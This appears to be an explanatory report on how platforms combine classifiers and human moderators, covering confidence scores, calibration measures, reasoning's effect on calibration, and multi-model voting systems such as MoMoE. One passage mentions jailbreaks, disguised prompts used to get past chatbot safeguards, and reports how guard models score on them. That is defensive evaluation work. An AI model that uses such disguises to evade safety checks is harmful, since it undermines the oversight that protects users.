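# Communicating classifier uncertainty and expert disagreement to human content moderators

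## How classifiers and human moderators share decisions

Content moderation means deciding which posts on an online platform break its rules and what to do about them. Large platforms receive far more posts than people could read, so they run classifiers, models that predict whether a post breaks a rule, on nearly everything users publish. A classifier may be a small model built for one purpose, such as detecting nudity, or a large language model given a written prompt. Human moderators, paid or volunteer, judge a small share of posts, mostly those that a classifier has flagged or other users have reported.

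A moderation system can sometimes estimate which of its classifications are likely to be wrong. It can show the moderator this estimate as a number, a warning mark, or a note that several models gave different answers or that people tend to disagree about similar posts. How much this helps depends on how good the estimate is and how a busy moderator uses it.

### From publication to appeal

Suppose a user posts a photo of a car park at night with the caption "Fresh snow, message me". The user may be a ski instructor or a cocaine dealer. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said in 2024 that its automated systems check posts against its rules at publication, and that most posts either clearly break the rules or clearly don't. This post is harder to judge, and a classifier for drug sales labels it a "violation" with a confidence score of 0.62. The score is meant to estimate how likely the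 label is to be right, but it is informative only if labels with that score are right about 62% of the time.

The platform then compares the score with thresholds that its staff have chosen. In *How We Review Content*, King and Gotimer (2020) explained that Meta's system might remove a post if it was near-certain of a violation, and queued the post for a review team if it was less certain. The US public radio station WYSU (2025) reported that by May 2025 Meta was also using large language models to screen out of human review some posts that it was "highly confident" broke no rule, which left reviewers more time for the rest. The snow post falls between these two extremes, so it goes to a moderator. Passing a post from automatic handling to a moderator, or from one moderator to others, is called escalation.

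Review capacity, the share of posts that moderators have time to check, is limited, so Meta ranks posts for review by severity (how much harm the post could do), virality (how fast people are sharing it) and the likelihood that it breaks a rule. That order makes sense for preventing harm, but it does not favour the cases where the classifier is least sure. Other things being equal, a post with a 95% chance of being a violation comes before one with a 62% chance, although the moderator will usually confirm the classifier's label on the 95% post. A doubtful post that forty people have seen may wait a long time. King and Gotimer acknowledged in 2020 that review teams would become less likely to look at low-severity reports about posts that few people were seeing or sharing.

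Meta also has a queue for the opposite error, when the classifier is about to take down a harmless post. According to Meta's explanation, as reproduced by CYRILLA, an online database of digital-rights law, this High-Impact False Positive Override (HIPO) channel ranks posts by how sensitive the topic is, how many views they are predicted to get, who shared them, and how likely the classifier's label is to be a false positive. Here an estimate of the classifier's own error does help decide which posts get a second look, though reviewers reach them only where capacity allows.

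Automation routes the snow post to a reviewer with suitable language and subject knowledge, a step that Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* described in 2022. In 2024, Meta listed the main tools on the reviewer's screen: a standard layout for each type of reported content, an interface that reviewers can customise, a search function for the rules and training materials, highlighting for slurs and for the names of dangerous organisations in the region, and tooltips that define certain words and explain how they should affect the decision. These tools help with vocabulary and rules, but none helps the reviewer judge how far to trust the classifier's label. The list includes no confidence score and no low-confidence flag to mark a post's label as unreliable, though Meta may show these without listing them.

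The reviewer then removes the post or leaves it up, and Meta uses the decision as training data, so one person's answer about snow affects how the classifier treats later posts. Platforms normally tell users when they remove a post. In a filing with California's attorney general covering late 2025, TikTok said it usually also gives the reason and a way to appeal. If a classifier removed the post alone, a person may review it for the first time on appeal.

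### Paid reviewers and volunteers

Paid reviewers, many of whom work for outside contractors, apply one rulebook to posts from strangers around the world. Meta gives its reviewers at least 80 hours of instructor-led training, followed by practice on a copy of the review system. After that, they work quickly. *The Trauma Floor* (2019), Casey Newton's investigation for The Verge of a Facebook contractor's office in Phoenix, described a reviewer who spent less than 30 seconds on each item and handled up to 400 a day. Videos can take longer. A former Facebook moderator quoted in *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from RMIT University in Australia, said that moderators have to watch a disturbing video to the end and work out exactly where it breaks a policy.

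Contractors also answer for accuracy. In a second article that year, *Bodies in Seats*, Newton reported that the contract for a Facebook moderation site in Tampa required 98% accuracy. These figures are seven years old and current contracts may differ, but how accuracy is measured matters more than the number. An auditor rechecks a sample of a reviewer's decisions and counts a decision as accurate if the auditor agrees with it. When sensible people would disagree about a post, the reviewer does best by guessing what the auditor would choose.

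Each Reddit community has its own volunteer moderators, who write local rules on top of Reddit's general ones. They decide when to work and which reports to open, and they have no employer's quota. They also set up much of their own automation, including a tool called AutoModerator, which removes or holds posts that match patterns they write. Users who object to a removal write to the same team that made it.

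The larger difference between volunteers and paid reviewers is how much they know about the community. Volunteers often recognise regular members, running jokes and ongoing quarrels. A paid reviewer opening the snow post sees an unknown account, whereas the moderator of a skiing forum may know that the poster teaches on the local slope. When a warning says that the classifier is unsure, a paid reviewer working to a quota may not have time to look further, while a volunteer may already have the missing information. Results from one group therefore need checking before anyone applies them to the other.

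### The division of work in 2026

Meta is moving a large part of review from people to models. In March, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement and rely less on outside vendors, which include Accenture according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The models will handle repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas where offenders keep changing tactics, such as scams and drug sales. They would also handle the snow post. People will remain responsible for the policies, for training and evaluating the models, and for the highest-stakes decisions, including reports to law enforcement. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), a model takes over only after it has consistently performed better than the existing systems in all of the company's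 tests.

Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) says the Financial Times reported in June that large language models had replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review, and that Meta planned for AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. Accounts of the same story differ on when the models replaced that half. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says 2025, while 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) says 2026.

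In Meta's tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations. Employees told the Financial Times that the models still blocked or hid harmless posts and that the company had too few measures of their performance, which Meta rejects. The test results are compatible with the employees' claim about harmless posts, because a model can make fewer errors than human reviewers overall but more on satire or on slurs that a group uses about itself. Moderators would most want a warning on those posts.

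Published error rates do not settle the matter because they measure mistakes as a share of all content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items users produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That could mean up to 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion items, and the figure does not show what share of all removals was mistaken.

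Sources also differ on who hears appeals. Meta states that people make the final decision when a user appeals against the disabling of an account, and 凤凰网科技 reported that appeals usually go to human reviewers. But Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, found in July that users whose accounts Meta had deleted by mistake could often appeal only to more AI. Both claims can be true if automated steps reject many appeals before a person sees them.

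TikTok relies on automation at least as heavily. IT-Online reported that it removed 184.0 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, and that automated systems detected and took down 178.0 million of them, or 97%. TikTok reinstated 8.8 million videos after further review, equal to about 5% of the removals. In the European Union, its systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025, according to the trade site Global Dating Insights.

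TikTok and Meta have both been cutting staff, though AI did not replace all of the lost jobs. The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) reports that TikTok did not attribute its July layoffs to AI moderation and said it was centralising work in "key operating hubs". The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) reports that TikTok was to cut about 300 jobs in Dublin overall, even after creating 320 new ones. Dan Israel's *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (2026) links the cuts in Ireland and Spain to both AI and the transfer of some work elsewhere. RMIT counted 720 jobs at risk at one Dublin contractor that moderates content and trains AI.

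As models take over the easy posts, the remaining human moderators will probably see a higher proportion of doubtful ones. They need to know why a post is doubtful, not just that it is.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

A score of 0.62 looks the same whatever produced it, and at least three different things can.

A classifier's training data may not include the language used in a post. If dealers replace "snow" with an emoji that acquired its drug meaning last month, a classifier trained on last year's posts has little basis for labeling it correctly. Training on newer examples can fix this. Until then, such posts are hard to handle, because the classifier may also give a wrong label a high score when the wording is absent from its training data.

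Familiar wording can also be hard to classify when context or a clear rule is missing. "See you after school" can be a threat or an arrangement to walk home, depending on the messages before it. King and Gotimer gave bullying as an area that needs human review for this reason. In other cases the rule is unclear, as when a ban on selling drugs leaves open whether an advertisement for cannabis seeds counts. More training on the same isolated posts will not help much with either problem. The moderator needs to see the rest of the conversation in the first case, and the policy team needs to write the rule in the second.

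Finally, informed people may disagree about the case. Two moderators may read the whole thread, know the rule against mocking victims of violence, and still disagree about whether a bombing survivor's bitter joke about the attack breaks it. More data can show how people divide over such a joke, but it cannot make either answer obviously correct.

A moderator has reason to set the label aside when the wording is unfamiliar to the classifier, to open the thread when context is missing, and to ask a colleague when people disagree about the case.

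### Disagreement among models, annotators and moderators

Systems often infer uncertainty from disagreement, so it matters who disagrees. A post's consensus level is how much several models, or several people, agree about it.

When a platform runs several models on the same post, they can produce conflicting results. Some systems combine the votes of expert models, which are classifiers that each specialise in one kind of content or rule. For example, a model for threats may vote to remove a post that a model for satire votes to keep.

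Annotators label posts to train or test a classifier but do not decide live cases. If three of five annotators mark a post as hateful and two do not, a developer who keeps only the majority label records the post as "hateful", the same as if all five had agreed. A classifier trained on that label gets no information about the disagreement.

Moderators disagree about live cases, where a decision removes someone's post or closes an account. How often they disagree has to be measured, and it varies with the rule and the community.

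Disagreement among models, among annotators and among moderators can differ, so none is a safe substitute for another. Several models trained on the same majority labels can agree about a joke that would divide moderators, or disagree about a misspelt sentence that any person would understand at once. Annotators may have worked from different instructions, or may never have visited the community where the post appeared.

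### Trust, reliance and initiative

Any signal helps only if it leads the moderator to act differently on the right posts. *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See's review of research on how people use automated systems, defines the calibration of trust as how closely a person's trust in the automation matches its capabilities. It treats trust as an attitude that guides reliance without fully determining it. For example, a reviewer who is behind on a quota may accept labels they distrust. Because moderators affect users through what they do, trust calibration here means matching a person's reliance on a system to how reliable the system is. This is separate from the calibration of scores, since a moderator can ignore well-calibrated scores.

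Moderators over-rely on a classifier if they follow it when it is wrong, and under-rely on it if they ignore it when it is right. Suppose a classifier labels 100 posts and gets 90 right. A moderator who accepts every label makes 10 errors, all from over-reliance. A more suspicious moderator who overturns 30 labels might correct all 10 wrong ones but also change 20 right ones, making twice as many errors, all from under-reliance.

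Lee and See also used "resolution" to mean how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of spam and 60% of satire. A moderator who trusts it equally on both may trust it the right amount on average, but too little on spam and too much on satire. Signals attached to individual posts are meant to improve resolution, which general advice to be more careful cannot do.

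At Meta, the classifier usually acts first and the person afterwards. In a mixed-initiative system, either may take the next step. The moderator of the skiing forum might ask a second model about the snow post, or write a rule that holds every post from a new account that contains "message me". The classifier might interrupt a moderator who is about to remove a post that people usually disagree about.

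## What a confidence score means and when it can be trusted

### What the number refers to

A moderator who sees "0.62" beside the snow post could read it as the probability that the post breaks a rule, the probability that the classifier's label is right, or the severity of the harm the post would do if it stayed up.

People easily confuse the probability of a violation with the probability that the label is right, because the two are often the same number. If the classifier gives the snow post a 0.62 chance of breaking the drug rule and labels it a violation, the label has a 0.62 chance of being right. The numbers differ when the label is "keep". If a platform treats posts scoring above 0.50 for toxicity as toxic, a post scoring 0.10 is labeled "keep", and that label has a 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 chance of being right. Labels are least certain for posts scoring near 0.50, so a moderator who mistakes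 0.10 for low confidence will recheck one of the safer labels in the queue.

This conversion gets harder when the platform uses a different threshold. If it removes only posts above 0.80, a post with a score of 0.70 stays up even though the classifier estimates a 70% chance of a violation. Leaving it up may be sensible if wrongful removals do more harm than missed violations, but a screen that showed "keep, 70% confident" would be wrong.

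Severity needs its own score, separate from the probability that content breaks a rule. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the documentation for the filters on Google's Gemini models, describes a score for each and notes that content can be low on one and high on the other. A mild insult can be almost certain to break a rule yet do little harm, while a vague message that might be a bomb threat may have a low probability score but a high severity score.

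Some scores estimate how readers will see a comment, not whether it breaks a forum's rules. Perspective API, a Google service that many publishers have used to score comments for toxicity, defined its score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive a comment as toxic, according to a passage that a user quoted on GitHub. A forum that allows swearing may therefore be right to keep a comment that scores 0.90. The instructions for a Perspective plugin for the forum software Discourse give the example of an affectionate message containing a swear word, which Perspective's standard model flags and its severe toxicity model does not. Yet the plugin's settings call the score a "confidence level".

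### How systems produce a score

A classifier built for one rule usually ends by computing a raw score, z, which can be any number. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts z to a number between 0 and 1. A raw score of 0 becomes 0.50, 0.49 becomes 0.62 and 3 becomes 0.95. The formula does not ensure that the result matches the share of posts with that score that actually break the rule, even though it looks like a probability.

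Developers can also train several copies of a classifier from different random starting points and average their outputs, a method called an ensemble. Five copies that return 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30 have an average of 0.62, and so do five copies that all return 0.62. The average doesn't show how much the copies disagree, but a system can report that disagreement separately as votes.

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A developer can ask it whether a post is safe and read the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" as the next token. If "unsafe" gets 0.31, "safe" gets 0.19 and other tokens share the rest, the confidence score for "unsafe" is 0.31 / (0.31 + 0.19), or 0.62. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored nine guard models this way in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. Guard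 models are language models that screen what people type into chatbots and what the chatbots answer.

Some companies do not give customers access to token probabilities. A developer can easily ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage instead, but that percentage is easy to misread. Models tend to overstate their accuracy. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites a test by Sun and colleagues in which every model overestimated its accuracy, by 20 to 60 percentage points. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's internal activity contains usable information about how accurate its answer is, but that the percentage it states is almost unrelated to that information. Asking for the answer and the percentage in one reply made matters worse, raising stated confidence on the hardest questions.

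Stated percentages also tend to be round numbers. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared them with token probabilities on nine sets of safe and unsafe chatbot texts, using the open model QwQ-32B. With each threshold set to flag at most 1% of safe texts, token probabilities caught 30.6% of unsafe texts on average, and stated percentages caught 10.0%. Both scores ranked the texts similarly, but the stated percentages were probably too coarse for such a strict threshold. Training can improve stated percentages. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model trained to avoid confident errors made most of its remaining errors at low confidence.

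A confidence score's meaning also depends on when the developer asks the model for it. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that a score given before reasoning estimates whether the model is likely to solve that kind of problem, whereas a score given afterwards estimates whether its answer is right. A moderator looking at a label needs the later score.

Finally, a developer can run the same prompt several times with some randomness and count the answers. If the model labels the snow post a violation in six runs out of ten, the agreement is 0.6. This method doesn't require access to token probabilities, but ten runs cost about ten times as much as one. A model that makes the same mistake every time also scores 1.0.

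### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, developers take posts whose correct labels they know, sort them into bins by confidence, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Here is an invented example with 1,000 posts.

| Average confidence | Posts | Right labels | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 195 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
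| 0.55 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of posts in each bin. Here it is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.065, or 6.5%. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so it doesn't show that this classifier is overconfident in the two upper bins and underconfident in the lowest one.

The Brier score is the average, across all posts, of the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right label, 0 for a wrong one). A right label at 0.95 confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum, while a wrong label at the same confidence adds 0.9025. Lower scores are better, and the score for these 1,000 posts is 0.151.

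Both measures are reliable only with enough posts. If a bin has 100 posts and the true accuracy is 80%, the measured accuracy will often be four points too high or too low by chance alone, so a small gap in a small bin means little.

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models, and all had an average expected calibration error above 10%, which they treated as poor. The lowest averages were 14.4% on users' prompts and 11.4% on chatbots' responses. Several models gave confidence scores above 90% to most of their labels, including many that were wrong. These models are now two years old, and they screened chatbot conversations, not social media posts.

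### Correcting scores with Platt scaling

Developers can often repair calibration without retraining the classifier. Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999, replaces the raw score z with a × z + b before applying the sigmoid. The developer chooses a and b to fit a set of labelled posts that the classifier did not train on. A value of a below 1 pulls extreme scores towards the middle, and b shifts all scores up or down.

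Suppose the best fit is a = 0.6 and b = −0.3. A post with a raw score of 3 used to get a probability of 0.95. Its new raw score is 0.6 × 3 − 0.3 = 1.5, which the sigmoid turns into 0.82. A post with a raw score of 1 drops from 0.73 to 0.57.

Temperature scaling is a simpler method that only divides the raw scores by one number. Liu and colleagues found that it helped most when guard models classified chatbot responses, while contextual calibration worked better for users' prompts. Contextual calibration measures which label a model tends to assign when the input has no real content, then corrects for that bias, so it needs no labelled posts.

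As long as its slope a is positive, Platt scaling keeps posts in the same order from least to most likely violation. This limit matters for moderators because a harmless joke that the classifier ranked above a real threat stays above it.

### Why calibration is not enough

If a developer replaced every confidence score for the 1,000 posts with 0.795, the classifier's overall accuracy, only one bin would remain. Its confidence would equal its accuracy, so ECE would fall from 0.065 to 0. The scores would be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors, because right and wrong labels would all have the same score.

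Suppose 5% of posts on a platform break a rule, and a classifier gives every post a 5% chance of breaking it. The classifier labels every post "keep" with 0.95 confidence. It is right 95% of the time, so its confidence matches its accuracy, but it finds no violations.

A separate measure, the area under the curve (AUC), captures how well confidence distinguishes right labels from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 1 means that every right label has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the example, the original scores have an AUC of about 0.70, and the constant score has 0.50. The Brier score also worsens with the constant score, rising from 0.151 to 0.163, because it depends on both calibration and the separation of right from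 wrong labels.

Scores can also separate right labels from wrong ones perfectly and still be misleading as percentages. This would happen if every right label had a confidence of 0.52 and every wrong one 0.51. A platform could use those scores to decide which posts moderators check first, but should not show them to moderators as percentages.

### A 2026 test on moderation decisions

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, measured both properties on moderation tasks in October. They tested Jev and Laya, two "System One Models", which read rules and posts in ordinary language but return a choice and a number instead of written text. In a supplementary test of confidence, each model judged 2,550 comments from six Reddit communities, including ones for debate, Excel and Pokémon trading. Half of the comments broke a community rule. The model had to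 name the rule a comment broke or answer that it broke none, and naming the wrong rule counted as an error.

Jev's confidence best separated right answers from wrong ones when its prompt included rules from the community and five similar past decisions. That version was right on 69.5% of comments. It gave 48.7% of its decisions a confidence of 0.8 or above, and 84.5% of those were right, compared with only about 55% of the rest. Sending the less confident half to moderators would therefore focus their time on the decisions most likely to be wrong. But the platform would still act on about 190 errors in the confident half, roughly a quarter of all Jev's mistakes, before any moderator saw them.

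Laya was underconfident in all six versions of the test, by 7.3 to 20.7 percentage points. Platt scaling could correct underconfidence alone, but Laya's AUC was also close to chance, at 0.489 to 0.598. In the version that supplied past decisions without written rules, its average confidence was 22.1% when it was right and 22.2% when it was wrong, so a moderator would learn almost nothing from a low-confidence flag based on those scores.

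Even Jev's scores did not mean the same thing on every task. On posts from the social network Bluesky, which Jev only had to call safe or unsafe, 94.3% of its decisions with a score of 0.8 or above were right. On comments from a much wider range of Reddit communities, where it had to pick the exact rule, only 67.6% were. A moderator who learned to trust a score of 0.8 on the Bluesky task would trust it far too much on the Reddit task.

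The Bluesky test also shows that ranking can improve while calibration gets worse. When Jev gave a direct probability that a post was unsafe, adding five past examples to the prompt raised its AUC for ranking unsafe posts above safe ones from 0.902 to 0.940, but also raised its ECE from 3.0% to 7.1%.

These tests evaluated models without moderators. The Reddit test also used equal numbers of violations and harmless comments, whereas most posts in live traffic break no rule, so a platform could not assume the same accuracy at the same threshold.

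### What longer reasoning does to confidence

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before answering, and developers can let them reason for longer. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) found that longer reasoning made models' confidence judgments worse on an unusual task. The models read statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and judged how confident the scientists had been in each one, from "low" to "very high".

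The study measured how well Gemini 2.5 Flash could guess the scientists' confidence. As its reasoning allowance increased from 0 to 384 tokens, its overestimate of their confidence rose from 6% to 21.3%. Its accuracy started at 41.7%, peaked at 45.0% with a short allowance, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. Letting the model search the web raised accuracy to 88.3%. These results are only indirect evidence about moderation labels, because guessing other people's confidence is different from a model detecting errors in its own answers.

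Chegini and colleagues studied a task closer to moderation, training a small model, Llama-3-8B, to detect unsafe text and running it with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved overall accuracy. But when the threshold was set to flag at most 1% of safe texts, the model caught 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without it. Reasoning had pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, even when they were wrong. In one example, the score for a harmless text rose from 9% "unsafe" to 99% during reasoning, so a moderator would see the error presented as nearly certain.

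Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) offer an explanation in *The Cost of Reasoning*, based on tests of models that read images as well as text. Such a model has usually settled on an answer in its reasoning before it writes the answer out, so the answer's tokens are highly predictable whether or not the reasoning was sound. Their probability then mostly reflects how well the answer matches the preceding text. Agreement across ten separate runs held up as a confidence measure when the models reasoned, and often became a better one, because each run could reach a different answer.

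The evidence on stated percentages is more mixed. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that slow, exploratory reasoning improved calibration, even in ordinary models given only three examples of it in the prompt. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after they worked through a problem. On logic puzzles, GPT-5.4's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.483 to 0.286, while Claude's rose from 0.341 to 0.472. On mathematics, both models' calibration improved.

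Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that too much reasoning makes models overconfident, but their evidence is weak. It comes mainly from one small model answering 47 trick questions, and that model's expected calibration error (ECE) improved from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning. They also report that the model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than 25 points throughout. This seems inconsistent with the ECE figures, because ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

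Longer reasoning affects different scores differently. It most clearly damages token probabilities, so a platform that turns on reasoning in its classifier should recheck calibration and ranking before showing moderators the new scores. Averaging the scores from runs with and without reasoning may also help, as it did when Chegini and colleagues had models detect chatbot answers unsupported by their source documents.

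### New slang, topics and languages

Calibration describes a classifier's record on a particular set of posts. When the posts change, the record may no longer apply.

New slang, such as the drug emoji mentioned earlier, can produce confident mistakes. If the classifier gives a dealer's post a 0.03 chance of breaking a rule, it labels the post "keep" with 0.97 confidence, and a system that flags only low-confidence labels will not flag it. Running the classifier repeatedly may not reveal the mistake either, because a model that has not learned the new meaning is likely to miss it each time.

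A change in what people post about can make scores miscalibrated, even when the classifier identifies every word correctly. Suppose that in a normal week 100 posts mentioning "snow", which is also slang for cocaine, get a score of 0.80, and 80 of them are drug advertisements. During a blizzard, another 100 people write harmless posts with similar wording that get the same score. Now 80 of the 200 posts are advertisements, so a post scored 0.80 has only a 40% chance of being a violation.

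Kale tested the effects of language and local knowledge separately. Translating questions into Marathi, an Indian language, barely changed GPT-5.4's calibration and changed Claude's slightly more. Kale then tested the models on 201 questions about local events that native speakers had written from Marathi news reports. For confidence stated before answering, ECE rose from 0.195 on English trivia to 0.421 on these questions for GPT-5.4, and from 0.071 to 0.378 for Claude. The AUCs fell to 0.521 and 0.558, so confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

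The local questions differed from the trivia in other ways, as Kale acknowledges. None of them concerned moderation, but moderation often depends on this kind of local knowledge, such as a local politician's nickname or an insult used in only one region. A classifier that handles translated test posts well may be badly calibrated on what people in that region write.

People can also change their wording on purpose to get past a chatbot's safeguards. Liu and colleagues tested guard models on these disguised prompts, called jailbreaks. One model, WildGuard, still identified harmful prompts well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of 92.8%. But its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 34.9%. A model can therefore classify prompts well and still give unreliable confidence scores.

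A platform-wide average can hide these failures. If 95% of posts are in English with an ECE of 0.03, and 5% are in Marathi with an ECE of 0.30, the overall ECE will be at most 0.044. The platform therefore has to measure calibration separately for each language, using recent posts. Platt scaling can then correct the Marathi scores if the classifier still ranks those posts well, but fitting it requires enough labelled Marathi posts.

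The same post can get a different score after a classifier is updated. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published an account of researchers who used Perspective to rescore old text from the language model GPT-3. A toxicity figure fell from 0.75 when the text first appeared to 0.62 on rescoring, because Google had updated Perspective in the meantime. A threshold of 0.70 would have given opposite results on the two dates. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will end on December 31, 2026, with no direct migration help for customers. Those who switch to another classifier will have to calibrate its scores on their own posts and choose new thresholds.

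## Agreement and disagreement among several models

A platform that runs several models on the same post can show the moderator the vote count. "Four of five models would remove this" is easier to read than a score of 0.62, and it sounds like a panel's verdict. But the count does not show how often a four-to-one majority is right, which depends on what each model predicts and whether the models tend to make the same mistakes.

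### How Mixture of Moderation Experts combines votes

Mixture of Moderation Experts (MoMoE) is a research system for Reddit that turns the votes of several models into a short card for the moderator. *MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. One has seven expert models, each trained on moderators' past decisions in one community, such as r/politics or r/AskHistorians. The other has five, each trained on one kind of violation: incivility, low-effort or off-topic comments, bad-faith or unsupported arguments, spam and misinformation, and breaches of a community's rules for how discussions should run. Each expert is a small language model that answers "True" (remove) or "False" (keep).

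Suppose someone posts a comment containing "go back to your country" and "lmao". The system first weights each expert model by its relevance to the comment, using one of two methods. In classification-based allocation, a separate classifier estimates the probability that the comment belongs to each community or violation type, and these probabilities become the weights. In similarity-based allocation, the system converts comments into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then gives more weight to the expert models whose communities or violation types contain similar comments. The weights add up to 1 under both methods.

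Each expert model then reads the comment, the comment it replies to and the relevant rules, and votes on whether to remove the comment. The system can follow the simple majority, or it can add up the weights of the expert models that voted to remove the comment and remove it if the total is above 0.5.

Finally, OpenAI's GPT-4o receives a log of the weights and votes, which Goyal and colleagues call the trace, and writes an explanation with three levels. A moderator can stop after the one-line summary or read on. The published sample card has this content:

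| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Summary | A recommendation to review the comment for hate speech, marked "Low Consensus" |
| Key points | The most relevant expert model, "Civility and Respect", and its weight of 0.35 |
| | The vote count, given as "2/5 experts – Review" |
| Trace | The system's decision, "REMOVE", with a confidence of 0.58 |
| | Two phrases listed as "salient spans": "go back to your country" and "lmao" |

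The card is short, but a moderator could easily misread it. The summary recommends a review, while the trace records a decision to remove. The second key point reads as if two expert models had recommended a review, but they can only vote to remove or keep, and the recommendation comes from GPT-4o. The published prompt gives GPT-4o three worked examples, rather than cutoffs, for deciding when to recommend a review or call a consensus low.

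### Why 0.58 is not the chance of being right

If only two of the five expert models voted to remove the comment, a simple majority would have kept it, but a weighted sum can still remove it. In the table below, only the 0.35 weight comes from the card. The other weights and the votes are invented to fit it.

| Expert model | Weight | Vote | Adds to removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civility and respect | 0.35 | Remove | 0.35 |
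| Bad-faith arguments | 0.23 | Remove | 0.23 |
| Low effort or off-topic | 0.18 | Keep | 0 |
| Structure of discussions | 0.14 | Keep | 0 |
| Spam and misinformation | 0.10 | Keep | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.58 |

Two expert models outvote three because the system rates them as more relevant, and their combined weight of 0.58 matches the confidence on the card. The card's confidence is plausibly that combined weight, but Goyal and colleagues also log a confidence for each expert model and give no formula for the single figure that the moderator sees.

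If 0.58 is the weighted sum, it measures the share of relevance assigned to the models that voted to remove. It does not account for how often those models are right. The sum would be 0.58 whether the civility model was right about 95% or 55% of similar comments. If all five models voted to remove, the sum would be 1.00, even though they could all be wrong.

MoMoE's test results show how misleading such a figure could be. On 30 communities that the expert models had not been trained on, the best community version had an F1 score of 0.72 and the best violation version 0.67. Moderators had removed half of the test comments, so a system that removed every comment would also have scored 0.67. The violation version built on Meta's Llama model caught about 80% of the comments that moderators had removed, but moderators had removed only 53% to 54% of the comments it chose for removal. A developer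 would have to compare the weighted sum with moderators' decisions and correct it, as with any raw score, before using it as a probability.

That correction might not carry over from one community to another. In a test where 5% of comments were violations, the best community version had an AUC of 0.90 for the video game forum r/Overwatch and 0.71 for r/hillaryclinton. The same vote count is therefore more reliable in r/Overwatch than in r/hillaryclinton.

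### What low consensus means among specialists

Expert models trained on different rules check for different violations, so a split vote among them does not suggest a hard case in the way that a split among people answering the same question does. A death threat is uncivil but is not spam, so the spam model is right to vote "keep", and an obvious violation may get only one vote out of five for removal. As a possible explanation for why adding more of these models did not help, Goyal and colleagues similarly suggest that most communities would want a comment removed if any one model finds a violation.

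Community models can also disagree without any of them being unsure. A one-line joke is normal in r/AskReddit and against the rules in r/AskHistorians. If the model for each forum correctly predicts its own moderators' decisions, the two models will disagree about the joke, and a moderator of a third forum needs to know which of the two forums has rules more like their own. A message such as "The history forum's model would remove this, but the general forum's would not" would tell the moderator what the disagreement is about, which "low consensus" does not.

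A vote count can also overstate how many models influenced a decision. With a weighted sum, any expert model whose weight is above 0.5 decides the case regardless of the other votes. Under classification-based allocation, a single model decided 72.7% of the community version's cases and 69.3% of the violation version's. The civility model alone decided 38.5% of the violation version's cases. A card reading "5/5 experts" would be accurate in such a case, but four of the votes could not have changed the outcome. Similarity-based allocation spread the weights more evenly, and at least three expert models were needed in 87% of decisions.

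### What the check on explanations left open

A language model can misreport a log when summarising it. Goyal and colleagues read 120 of GPT-4o's explanations, four from each of the 30 communities, and found that all of them matched the trace. The true mismatch rate is therefore probably below about 2.5%.

An explanation can match the trace even when the decision it supports is wrong. If the civility model misclassifies a quotation from a racist speech as an insult, a faithful explanation will include the model's vote to remove it. The expert models return only a vote. GPT-4o then picks out "salient spans", the phrases that probably led to the decision, but nobody tested whether those phrases affected the votes. One way to test this would be to delete "go back to your country" from the comment and see whether the civility model changes its vote.

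No moderator used the cards in the study, which Goyal and colleagues list as a limitation. It is therefore unknown whether a moderator who sees "Low Consensus" reads the comment more carefully or just accepts the word "REMOVE" further down.

### Counting communities with Crossmod

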